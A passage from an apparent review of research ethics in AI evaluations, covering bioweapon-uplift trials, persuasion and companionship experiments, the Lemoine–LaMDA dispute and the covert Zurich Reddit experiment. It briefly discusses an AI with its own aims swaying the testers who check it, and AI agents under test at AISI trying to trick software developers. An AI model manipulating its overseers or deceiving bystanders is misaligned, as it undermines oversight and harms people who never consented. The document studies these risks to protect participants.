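| Consent | Written; the materials stressed that taking part was voluntary | The form's wording, including any warning about sensitive skills |
| Pay | An hourly rate, plus a bonus for completing the study | The amounts |
| Training and supervision | Safety training online and in person; safety officers present throughout | How often the officers stepped in |
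| Review | An institutional review board, a biosafety committee and an expert advisory board | What changes they asked for |
| Withdrawals | 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, including two who withdrew within 48 hours | Their reasons |
| Injuries | Nothing | Whether there were any |
| Follow-up | Ended on the last day of the trial | Any later effects |

The most serious gap is that the paper does not say whether anyone was injured. It claims to meet CONSORT 2025, the guidelines for reporting randomised trials, which ask researchers to report the harms in each group. Even if none of the 153 participants had been injured, the true injury rate could be as high as about 2%. But together they spent more than 20,000 hours in the laboratory, and a log of their cuts, spills and near misses would have been very useful to review boards considering similar studies.

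The researchers also did not report a measure of distress. The closest measure was a standard workload questionnaire, on which average frustration fell in both groups between the first week and the last. The final ratings leave out people who had already quit, who may have been the most frustrated.

The researchers chose materials that posed little risk to participants or the public. The human cells had tested negative for pathogens, the bacteria belonged to a harmless strain, and the virus does not cause disease and cannot reproduce on its own. The researchers also kept the tasks biologically separate, so that completing them all would not produce anything dangerous. Because the materials were so safe, it was reasonable to start all 153 people at once instead of beginning with small groups, as the British COVID-19 trial did.

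The pay may have made it harder to leave. Under the consent terms, anyone who withdrew would still be paid for their time, but the bonus was for people who completed the study. A large enough bonus could have kept someone in the laboratory after they became uneasy. Participants attended an average of 37 of 39 sessions, perhaps because they enjoyed the work or wanted the bonus. Without the payment amounts, a reader can't tell which explanation is more likely.

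Safety officers had to watch the participants, which conflicted with the study's aim of finding out how beginners manage alone. When an officer stops a participant from making a dangerous mistake, the participant learns something that a beginner working in secret would not. The officer should still step in, but researchers could publish the number of interventions so that review boards can judge how risky the tasks were and other readers can judge how much outside help the participants received.

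The AI companies normally run safety classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and replies. These were off during the trial, so participants could get answers that ordinary customers could not. The researchers recorded the participants' AI chats and searches and installed monitoring software on the study computers. Monitoring helps protect the public, but it also creates a record of identifiable students asking how to make a virus, although a harmless one. The paper does not say how long the researchers will keep those records or whether the police could obtain them.

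### Skills and knowledge that participants take home

Any uplift that a study of this kind finds is a real increase in its participants' abilities. By the end of the trial, 95 participants could keep human cells alive to the required standard, 23 had produced the harmless virus and nine had completed all three core tasks. Universities routinely teach these skills, so the extra danger to the public was probably very small. It would be larger in a study whose tasks came closer to making a weapon, and larger still if the AI proved effective at teaching them.

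Biosecurity researchers use the term "information hazard" for true information that could help someone cause harm. A participant who learns such information may misuse it or repeat it to a friend who does. Knowing a sensitive method can also harm the participant, who may have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may attract suspicion if a related crime occurs, or may become a target for people who want the method. Any confidentiality agreement should at least let an injured participant tell a doctor exactly what they were handling.

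Researchers can vet applicants, as they did in the 2026 study of 527 teams. Hong and colleagues list no background check among their entry requirements, which is defensible when the skills are ordinary. Vetting makes participants less like the attackers they are meant to represent, but researchers have to accept that difference anyway. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, note that researchers can't simply recruit malicious people, so studies rely on students or professionals with different motives.

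Another precaution is to divide the tasks among participants so that nobody learns the whole sequence. But the researchers could then no longer measure how many people complete it, which was the main question in the Active Site trial.

Safe substitute tasks avoid much of the problem, provided that success at the substitute predicts success at the dangerous task. To check this, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes scoring each task on features such as the expertise, tools and time it requires, then testing whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on others with similar scores. Researchers would draw conclusions about a dangerous task only after this test.

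Researchers can compare safe tasks with one another, but they can't confirm a prediction about the dangerous task unless somebody carries it out. The validation procedure in the paper's appendix calls for measuring uplift on the target tasks themselves, which is what the substitutes are supposed to avoid. The method could still help researchers choose better substitutes.

### Consent and review when some details are secret

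Researchers have good reason to leave some things out of a consent form, because a form that explained which step in making a weapon each harmless task stood for would be a useful guide for a terrorist. Participants still need to know about the physical hazards, the AI's disabled safeguards, the monitoring, who is paying for the study, who will see the results and what they may not discuss afterwards. They should also be told that the skills they use may be sensitive. They don't need to know which pathogen the researchers have in mind or which step beginners find hardest.

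A review board can apply the Belmont Report's rule that undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal. The consent form can omit details that don't change the danger to the participant. But if a secret detail is the reason the work is dangerous, a person who hasn't been told it cannot give informed consent, and the researchers should choose another task or recruit people they can tell.

Secrecy also makes independent review harder. Members of an ordinary ethics committee may not know enough about biological weapons to judge a study, and they can't ask colleagues about a plan they have promised not to discuss. Active Site consulted an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, who considered the risks of publication and authorised it.

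Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by AI companies. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. That is reassuring, but a funder's representative should not help decide whether the results are released, particularly if they might embarrass the companies behind the funder.

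Other studies have revealed much less. In a study led by the research organisation RAND, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025. Two members of the RAND-led team also worked on the Active Site trial. The interviewees discussed 16 uplift studies, six of them in biology. They expected three of the 16 to remain unpublished because of commercial or security concerns. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, despite repeated invitations to others, so the interviews provide little information about what companies do internally.

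Developers publish some of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists nine public evaluations of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks, most of them by developers. It gives the number of participants as "Not provided" for four of them, three by Anthropic and one by Meta. It found public data for only one of the nine. Most of these evaluations involved written plans or questions, so injury was unlikely, but the participants may have learned sensitive information.

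The list covers models released up to November 2025 and doesn't record whether developers reported consent, payment or harm, so it can't show how much information newer system cards give about participants. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that, from these documents, "it's often very difficult to know what was actually done", including whether people had a day or a week for the task.

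The contractor Signature Science (2026) says it designs tests of how much AI models help people with biological and chemical laboratory work. Its short announcement contains nothing about the people who take part. When a contractor runs the laboratory and a developer supplies the model, they should agree in writing on who will treat and compensate an injured participant, because otherwise each may assume the other will.

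Paskov and colleagues report two suggestions for studies that can't be fully public. Advisory boards could review the information hazards, and researchers could publish a general account while giving the sensitive details only to approved readers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that government AI institutes keep confidential registers of planned studies, with an independent review of the methods before researchers collect any data.

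That review could easily cover the treatment of participants too. Much of the information that matters to them would not help anyone build a weapon. A company can withhold the name of a pathogen and still publish how many people took part, how it recruited and paid them, how many withdrew and whether anyone was hurt.

### Practical conflicts in running a trial

Paskov and colleagues record several difficulties that arise because changes that improve the measurement make demands on the participants. For example, rewards for success can imitate an attacker's motivation, but they also tempt people in the comparison group to use AI secretly. One interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where patients who aren't given the drug usually can't get it elsewhere.

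Active Site blocked AI tools, email and messaging on the study's devices and banned participants from studying the subject at home. Four of the 76 people in the internet group later admitted using AI, and seven gave no answer. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. Some interviewees recommended an amnesty at the end of a study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. An amnesty produces better data than threats, and it could also help people report accidents they had been afraid to mention.

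Another problem is that a trial can only measure what its participants do with a model now, while a company may want to know what people could do after years of practice. One interviewee thought that a complete novice might show little benefit at first and succeed with the same model six months later. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, whichever group they later joined. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More training might give a better estimate of the danger, but participants would also leave the trial more capable.

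A narrow task is safer and easier to study, but it leaves out other routes to the same harm. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. If a company used such a result to declare a model safe, participants would have helped support a conclusion that their work could not justify.

### Clinical-trial standards and the time they take

Medicine developed strict rules for trials because researchers can fool themselves and companies have money at stake in the results. Both reasons apply to AI. Active Site registered its main question before the trial began and finished its analysis plan before anyone linked the results to the groups. After the trial ended, the researchers had to lower the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, because the supplies they had provided made the first mark unrealistic. Blinding was useful here because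 they still didn't know which group the change would favour.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes even stricter statistical standards. It argues that trials should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. It also recommends that researchers who find no significant difference test whether the effect is small enough to be safe before calling it safe.

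Trials run to these standards are slow. The Active Site paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session and six months after the last. A company that wants to release a model next month can't wait that long. The models also changed during the trial. Participants received OpenAI's GPT-5 in the sixth week, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The trial therefore measured the effect of the models the three companies offered that summer, not of any particular model.

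Changing the model during a study also affects consent, because the new system may give more dangerous advice than the one a participant agreed to use. The Active Site protocol allowed for new models from the three companies, but the paper doesn't say whether participants knew this when they signed. In other studies, researchers may not notice that a model has changed. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees found that a model refused many more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Developers could prevent such changes by keeping a fixed version available until a study ends.

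To save time, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores with a formula based on earlier trials. Developers would then run human studies only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. This would expose fewer people to risk, but the formula would have to be based on many comparable trials, and the nine the paper lists used different tasks and scoring methods. The models in the Active Site trial came from companies whose systems had beaten experts on biology benchmarks, yet they helped beginners much less than most forecasters expected. A formula based on so little evidence might also err in the other direction, predicting low uplift for a model that needed a human trial.

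A standing protocol looks more practical for now. A review board could approve the tasks, the consent form and the safety rules once, then examine only what changes with each new model. The laboratory would keep its trained safety officers, and results from successive models would be easier to compare.

The need for speed is a much better reason to avoid large samples than to skip protections for participants. Recruiting and training 700 people takes months, but an injury log, a written rule for stopping the trial and an independent person to hear complaints add almost no time. Follow-up can continue after the company has made its decision. Researchers could telephone participants six months later to ask about their health, whether anyone had approached them about what they learned, and whether they had used their new skills.

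## Participants and staff whom an AI system may persuade or make dependent

Laboratory volunteers telephoned six months after a trial can usually say whether they have used the skills they learned, but people who have spent weeks talking to a chatbot may not know whether it changed their opinions or how much they have come to rely on it. Researchers can measure these effects by randomly assigning people to different conversations and comparing them afterwards, as they have done with thousands of members of the public. There is much less evidence about people who question AI systems for a living, and the best-known case concerns one engineer at Google.

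### Experiments that compare AI with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional fundraisers and ordinary people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) supported the work, and five of the eight researchers are affiliated with it. An earlier version appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

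In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The persuader was a person or an AI, assigned at random. In the first experiment, conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, and the researchers subtracted that group's change in agreement from everyone else's.

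| Human persuaders | Number | Main preparation | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

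All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results, and the AI kept a lead of 4.1 points.

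The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to replies of about 50 words, sent at human typing speed. Without that limit, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. Its advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. Accuracy mattered much less, as false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants who had read more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

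In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 participants had a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, raised the average donation by about 21p over the control group's. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity increased it by about 7p. The paper's claim of "more than 3x" compares these two effects, but the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie between 1.5p and 11.6p, so the gap of about 15p is more reliable than the ratio. The canvassers also had to type, so they couldn't use tone of voice or facial expression.

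Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the researchers had 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rate their opinions. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. The 1.9-point average is small, but it is consistent with larger changes in a few people. It would be the same if one person in ten had moved 19 points and nobody else had moved.

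The experiments had ethics approval, and the participants, unlike the Reddit users in a covert persuasion experiment, gave consent. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They kept the transcripts private, partly because many contain personal details and partly because other people could use them to train more persuasive models. They do not report in the paper's main text that anyone debriefed participants or told them which of the claims they had read were false.

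### The OpenAI and MIT trial of daily chatbot use

A 14-minute conversation can't show whether someone will come to depend on a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 adults for four weeks. Seven of the paper's eleven authors worked at the MIT Media Lab and the other four at OpenAI, whose product the study tested.

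Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) and separately to one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or any they liked), which made nine conditions. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes trouble in the rest of a person's life.

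The March 2025 version reported that people who used voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although this advantage shrank with heavy use. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The remaining finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot for longer tended to end the month lonelier and more dependent, and to spend less time with other people, a correlation that held after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

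Long conversations may have made participants lonelier, or people who were having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because the researchers assigned the kind of conversation but let participants decide how long to continue. It also provides little evidence about very heavy use, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged under 28.

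On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any change in the first few days.

An institutional review board approved the trial, and OpenAI says the researchers registered their plan beforehand. Most participants didn't seem to be at high risk. Nearly 72% had never used a companion chatbot, one designed to act as a friend or partner, and the average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had used companion chatbots before ended the trial more dependent than the others.

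One hazard came from the treatment itself, the expressive voice, which Fang and colleagues had instructed to be emotionally engaging. An AI classifier judged that about 14% of that voice's messages ignored the user's boundaries, compared with 3% of the text chatbot's. Some of these may only have been interruptions, since a voice system can cut people off mid-thought. Still, a research team could run a classifier like this every evening during a trial and change the instructions if one version is treating people badly.

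### Trials and surveys of AI companionship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's friendliness as the experimental treatment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers came mainly from AISI and the University of Oxford. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction, to make five versions of Llama 3.1, a model whose workings Meta makes public. The warmest version expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant.

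In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to a version and to either discussing their emotional lives or debating government policy. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions roughly a month later.

At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment had grown. Each week participants rated how sad they were that the conversations had finished. Their sadness rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, and those with warm versions scored about 6 points higher than those with cold ones. Users of warm versions also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but their emotional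 and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to a cold version.

Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest one. According to Kirk and colleagues, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level. Some participants in such a trial may therefore be using a similarly warm model at home.

The researchers also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more and more while liking it less and less, which they treat as a sign of developing dependency. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern, with roughly one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. About 800 people used warm versions, so the experiment may have caused some 35 cases. The researchers identified cases from trends in a few weekly and daily ratings, not by diagnosis, so they will have misclassified some people by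 chance. The evidence for a difference between warm and cold versions was also only moderate (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test).

Kirk and colleagues took more care of participants than most researchers in this field report doing. One body at AISI and another at Oxford reviewed the trial. Participants gave informed consent and received educational material every week. At the end, the researchers explained the study's aims and gave them advice on relationships with AI. During every conversation, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. They used it only for technical faults, and 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study.

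Those results are reassuring about sudden distress but less so about dependence, because someone growing fond of a chatbot has no reason to press a button marked "Report Harm" and may well say they are enjoying themselves. The weekly questions about sadness gave better warning of dependence. The trial's measurements stopped with the last session, so they don't show how long the attachment lasted or whether the closing advice helped.

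Longer-term evidence comes from people who had already chosen to use an AI companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and tried to survey them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for dropouts helps only as far as its assumptions hold. The users were also not randomly assigned to a companion.

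Other findings are more favorable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which a chatbot designed for wellness improved college students' well-being, compared with students who did not get it. The same paper cites an experiment in which daily texting with an AI reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. Given this evidence, a review board can't assume that a month with an AI companion will harm participants, and researchers can't promise in a consent form that it will help them.

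### Warnings, debriefing and vulnerable participants

People who know that a chatbot will try to change their minds may argue back harder than they would at home. The Belmont principles allow researchers to withhold this information only if the study requires it, and researchers can test whether it does. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-written did not reduce their effect, so hiding AI authorship may achieve less than people expect.

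A short pilot could settle the matter for a given study. Suppose the researchers warn half the people in the pilot that their partner will try to persuade them. If opinions move by 13 points without the warning and 12 with it, everyone in the main study can have the warning at almost no cost to the measurement. If the warning cuts the effect to 4 points, the committee at least knows that secrecy serves a purpose. (These figures are invented.)

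Researchers can also ask participants to consent to the secrecy. The form could say that the study concerns influence, that the partner may be a person or an AI, and that the researchers will explain some details only at the end. Anyone who dislikes these terms can decline. Those who accept may be more trusting than average, which would bias the result somewhat, but the researchers could estimate the bias by recording how many people refuse.

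Debriefing won't reverse every kind of change equally well. False beliefs about facts are the easiest to correct, although a participant may have picked up many of them. In the first three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants averaged about four conversations each, and someone who met the unrestricted AI every time would have read nearly 150 claims. Participants are unlikely to study a list that long, but the researchers had already fact-checked many of the conversations for their analysis. A team that does this could send each person only the false claims from their own conversations.

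Changed opinions are harder to address than factual errors, because a person may keep a new opinion after they have stopped believing the claims that led to it. Researchers could check for this by asking participants to rate their opinion again after the debriefing. They should not simply try to push everyone back to their first rating, because that would be a second round of persuasion and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. It would be fairer to correct the errors, present the best arguments on the other side and let participants decide.

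A long follow-up would be a good test of whether debriefing undoes an AI system's persuasion. On harmless topics, researchers could debrief a random half of the participants immediately and the rest after the follow-up. Without this comparison, they can't tell how much of the persuasion fades because of the debriefing and how much because participants forget.

Attachment may be the hardest effect to undo. Researchers can explain that they adjusted the chatbot to be warm, but a participant may have known that already and still miss the chatbot. Making sessions shorter or less frequent in the last week might hurt less than stopping abruptly on a fixed day. The trial by Kirk and colleagues did not test this, although the late rise in sadness suggests that researchers should plan the ending as carefully as the beginning.

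Deciding whether to include vulnerable people in trials is more difficult. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, argues that these companions intensify whatever emotional state a person brings to them. It also cites research in which people with weaker social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use was associated with lower well-being. A trial that excludes lonely or depressed people therefore leaves out many of the most likely customers and may understate the risks, but including them exposes the people researchers have most reason to worry about.

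A sample that represents the whole population doesn't avoid this dilemma. Suppose one adult in a hundred would react badly to a warm chatbot. A trial with 2,000 people would include about 20 of them, too few to change the average much, so the paper might report no harm. The researchers would have exposed those 20 people and learned nothing about them. Even a short experiment can harm many people if it is large. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, an earlier series of persuasion experiments had more than 76,000 participants. If one in a thousand had a lasting bad reaction, that would be about 76 people, even though the risk to each participant was very small.

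It seems best to begin by observing people who already use AI companions, since this adds no exposure, and then to run trials with people at low risk. If those trials leave an important question open, researchers could recruit a small number of vulnerable people, with a clinician on call and a written rule for when to intervene. For example, a 20-point rise in a participant's weekly score for sadness at parting from the chatbot, two weeks in a row, could trigger a telephone call. Intervening will make the chatbot look safer than it is, because it cuts the worst cases short. Researchers can correct for this by publishing how many people reached the trigger, which is also a useful measure of harm.

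### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine was a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI group. According to Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic*, he had been working since autumn 2021 on LaMDA, a system for building chatbots. CNN reported, in a story carried by ABC7, that he had exchanged thousands of messages with it before claiming it had become conscious.

He made this claim public in June 2022. Prater (2022) reported in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* that Lemoine compared LaMDA with a child who happened to know physics, and said Google had put him on leave after he published transcripts of their conversations. He later said that LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer. He told the press that he only introduced the two and that the chatbot hired the lawyer itself, as Lodewick (2022) recounts in *Google's suspended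 AI engineer corrects the record*.

Google said that a team of ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It accused him of "anthropomorphizing" conversational models, or seeing human qualities in them, according to Fortune (2023). Google dismissed him in July 2022. In a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google fires software engineer who claimed LaMDA AI chatbot is sentient*, the company cited persistent violations of its employment and data security policies. Kahn (2022) found in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that outside experts overwhelmingly sided with Google about the chatbot.

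Lemoine and Google agree on most of the events. Neither disputed that the conversations took place or that he published them, but they disagreed about what the conversations meant. In April 2023, nine months after his dismissal, Lemoine compared people's relationships with AI to those between owners and their dogs, and still spoke of "intelligent artifacts".

His case shows that someone with a technical job and years of experience at an AI company can talk to a system at length and come away convinced that it has an inner life. It can't show how often this happens or whether the conversations caused the belief. He may have talked to LaMDA for so long because he already thought a machine could be conscious.

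Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to warm or cold chatbots, so their trial gives some evidence about cause. After four weeks, participants with warm versions scored about 5 points out of 100 higher than those with cold ones on belief that AI systems are really conscious. A single session had no such effect. Repeated conversation can therefore shift this belief, but the average shift was small, much smaller than becoming sure enough to risk a career would require, and most participants still thought that AI was not conscious.

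### Whether the work affects testers' judgement

None of these trials measured such influence on professional testers, since the participants were members of the public. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues came close, because debaters could spend hours practising against a highly persuasive AI. But the researchers wanted to know how well the debaters then persuaded other people, not whether the AI had changed the debaters' own views. People have also staged role-plays in which one person plays a confined AI and another guards it, but a game between two humans is poor evidence of how a real system would affect a trained tester.

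Testers differ from the public in ways that could make them more or less susceptible. They know how the systems work and expect tricks, but they also spend far more than ten minutes a day with a model, and some test versions without the usual safeguards. Knowledge probably gives only partial protection, though the evidence here concerns knowledge of tax or housing policy, not of AI. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the policy under discussion and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more.

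Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with aims of its own might influence the people who check it. This influence would be hard to notice. Lemoine attracted attention because he disagreed with his employer in public, but a tester who came to trust a model too much would just report fewer problems, and a company that wanted to release the model would have little reason to ask why.

An employer could look for this effect without asking anyone about their beliefs. It would assign testers at random to the new model or a different one. Each tester would grade 50 saved replies before starting, 40 of which contain a known problem, and 50 similar replies after a month. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the average number of problems found falls from 36 to 30 among testers of the new model and from 36 to 35 among the others. The extra drop of five would suggest that working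 with the new model had made people more lenient. Persuasion might not be the cause, because exposure to harmful content can also dull people's reactions. In either case, the employer would know that it needed a reviewer who had not worked with the model.

An easier precaution is to have someone who has never talked to the model read a sample of the transcripts and grade them independently. This reader will still see the model's arguments, but the model can't flatter them by name or draw them into a long exchange. If the tester and the reader disagree often, and mostly in one direction, the team should find out why before it relies on the tester's conclusions.

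### Responding to dissent

In its statements, Google distinguished whether Lemoine was right about LaMDA from whether he had broken the company's rules. An employer could easily confuse these questions, but an employee can be right and still break the rules. The employee's health is a third question, and an unusual opinion is very weak evidence about it. People readily explain a belief by the character of the person who holds it, as when a Fox Business headline called Lemoine a Christian mystic, but his religion is not evidence about whether LaMDA was conscious.

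An employer should therefore answer the claim itself. Reviewers who have had little contact with the system could read the transcripts and test other explanations. If a chatbot claims to have feelings when a tester asks about them sympathetically, the reviewers could ask neutrally, or ask it to argue that it has none. If it agrees with every questioner, its answers are not evidence for either view. The reviewers should then give the employee written reasons and name somebody outside the team who can hear an appeal. Google said it had reviewed Lemoine's claims extensively, but a company that reviews a complaint about its own product will have trouble convincing the person who made it.

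Medical help is appropriate when a tester's behaviour would worry people in any job, for example because they have stopped sleeping, can't do their usual work or have threatened someone. A manager can offer time off and an appointment with a doctor who won't share the details with the company. The manager should respond to such behaviour in the same way whatever the tester believes about the model. Ordering an examination because of a tester's beliefs about an AI would teach other testers to hide their doubts, including doubts about safety that the company needs to hear.

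Many precautions work without anyone judging a tester's state of mind. The employer can rotate everybody after a set number of weeks with one model, so that a move carries no stigma. It can require two people to approve any increase in a model's access to computers or the internet, one of whom should not have been testing it. The person who has spent longest with a model should advise on its release but not decide alone. If the employer moves a dissenting tester to other work, it should let them finish writing up their evidence first and keep their pay and grade unchanged.

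## People drawn into AI tests without being asked

Some people encounter an AI system under test without knowing about the test, unlike testers, who can tell an employer if they start to doubt a model, and participants in persuasion trials, who have normally signed a consent form. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on an online debate forum to see whether the comments could change members' minds. In July 2026, AI agents under test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to trick the developers of a public software project.

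The Zurich researchers intended to involve the forum's members, while AISI did not intend to involve anybody. That affects how much blame each deserves, but it made little difference to the people who argued with somebody who didn't exist and learned the truth later. The forum members whose reactions the researchers measured were in effect research participants who had not consented, and the software developers were bystanders.

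### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Reddit is a website of discussion forums, most of them run by unpaid moderators. On one forum, r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The forum had 3.8 million members, and the researchers' AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments there, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the project took place between November 2024 and March 2025 and used dozens of accounts.

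404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that some of the accounts used false identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The AI also tailored its arguments to individual members using their Reddit histories, according to BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors*. Members had written those posts in public, but not to help a stranger work out how to persuade them.

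Researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. Their stated aim was to keep out anything harmful or unethical. They posted 1,700 comments over four months, about 14 a day, so they had time to read each one properly. Yet they approved comments that used false identities, and apparently didn't consider this an ethical problem.

Members learned about the experiment from their moderators, who posted a long announcement on 26 April 2025. Ho (2025) reports that the researchers had contacted the moderators as "part of a disclosure step". The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. *Zurich Uni's secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors' opinions* quotes their further objection that the forum was "a decidedly human space". This second complaint concerns harm to the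 whole group, because even members who never met one of the false accounts now have a reason to wonder whether sympathetic strangers on the forum are real.

The university had approved the study. In the first days after the announcement, it stood by that approval but said that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It is hard to see how both responses could be right, because either the reviewers knew about the false identities and shared the investigator's mistake, or they didn't know and their approval did not cover what the team did.

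Reddit removed the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action over what he called an "improper and highly unethical experiment". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university then announced that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had conducted the research.

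Withholding the paper denies the researchers a reward for ignoring consent, which may deter others. But the main result is already public. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the team found AI posts to be three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and people will keep repeating that figure without a published method to check it against. The university could have released a plain account of what the researchers did and how members reacted, without letting the team count it as a journal article.

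### Whether telling people would have ruined the study

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They also argued, in an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, that the subject was important enough to make the study "crucial", even if it meant disobeying the rules. This defence works only if they could not have learned the same thing openly, presumably because people react differently when they know they may be reading AI-written arguments.

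This argument has some merit. A paid volunteer who rates a government policy in a survey has little at stake. Someone who has posted an opinion under a familiar username may defend it harder, or may have come to the forum hoping to have their mind changed. Results from one setting may therefore not hold in the other. People who want to manipulate a forum for political ends also won't announce themselves, so a test with full disclosure would imitate the threat poorly.

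However, researchers can disclose an experiment without disclosing who wrote each comment. Hackenburg and colleagues did roughly this in their persuasion experiments. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators to announce that researchers would post some AI-written comments over the coming months, and then replied only to members who had signed up. Those members would have known about the study but not which comments were AI-written.

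People who sign up may not be typical, but the team was looking for a large effect. If the warning had halved the AI's persuasiveness, comments that were three to six times as persuasive as human ones would still have been one and a half to three times as persuasive. The researchers couldn't have known this in advance, but they could have learned it from a small pilot.

The moderators might well have refused, given their rule. The team would then have needed a less realistic design, such as having an AI reply to old posts and showing the replies to consenting readers. But asking permission is pointless if the researchers will go ahead after a refusal, and only the moderators could have refused on behalf of members who knew nothing about the plan.

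The false identities are much harder to defend than the hidden AI authorship. Researchers can test whether an AI argues well without having it claim to be a survivor of sexual assault. Such claims also spoil the measurement, because if a supposed trauma counsellor changed a member's mind, the researchers couldn't tell whether the argument or the invented qualification was responsible. Most human members presumably told the truth about themselves, so part of the AI's reported advantage may have come from its false identities.

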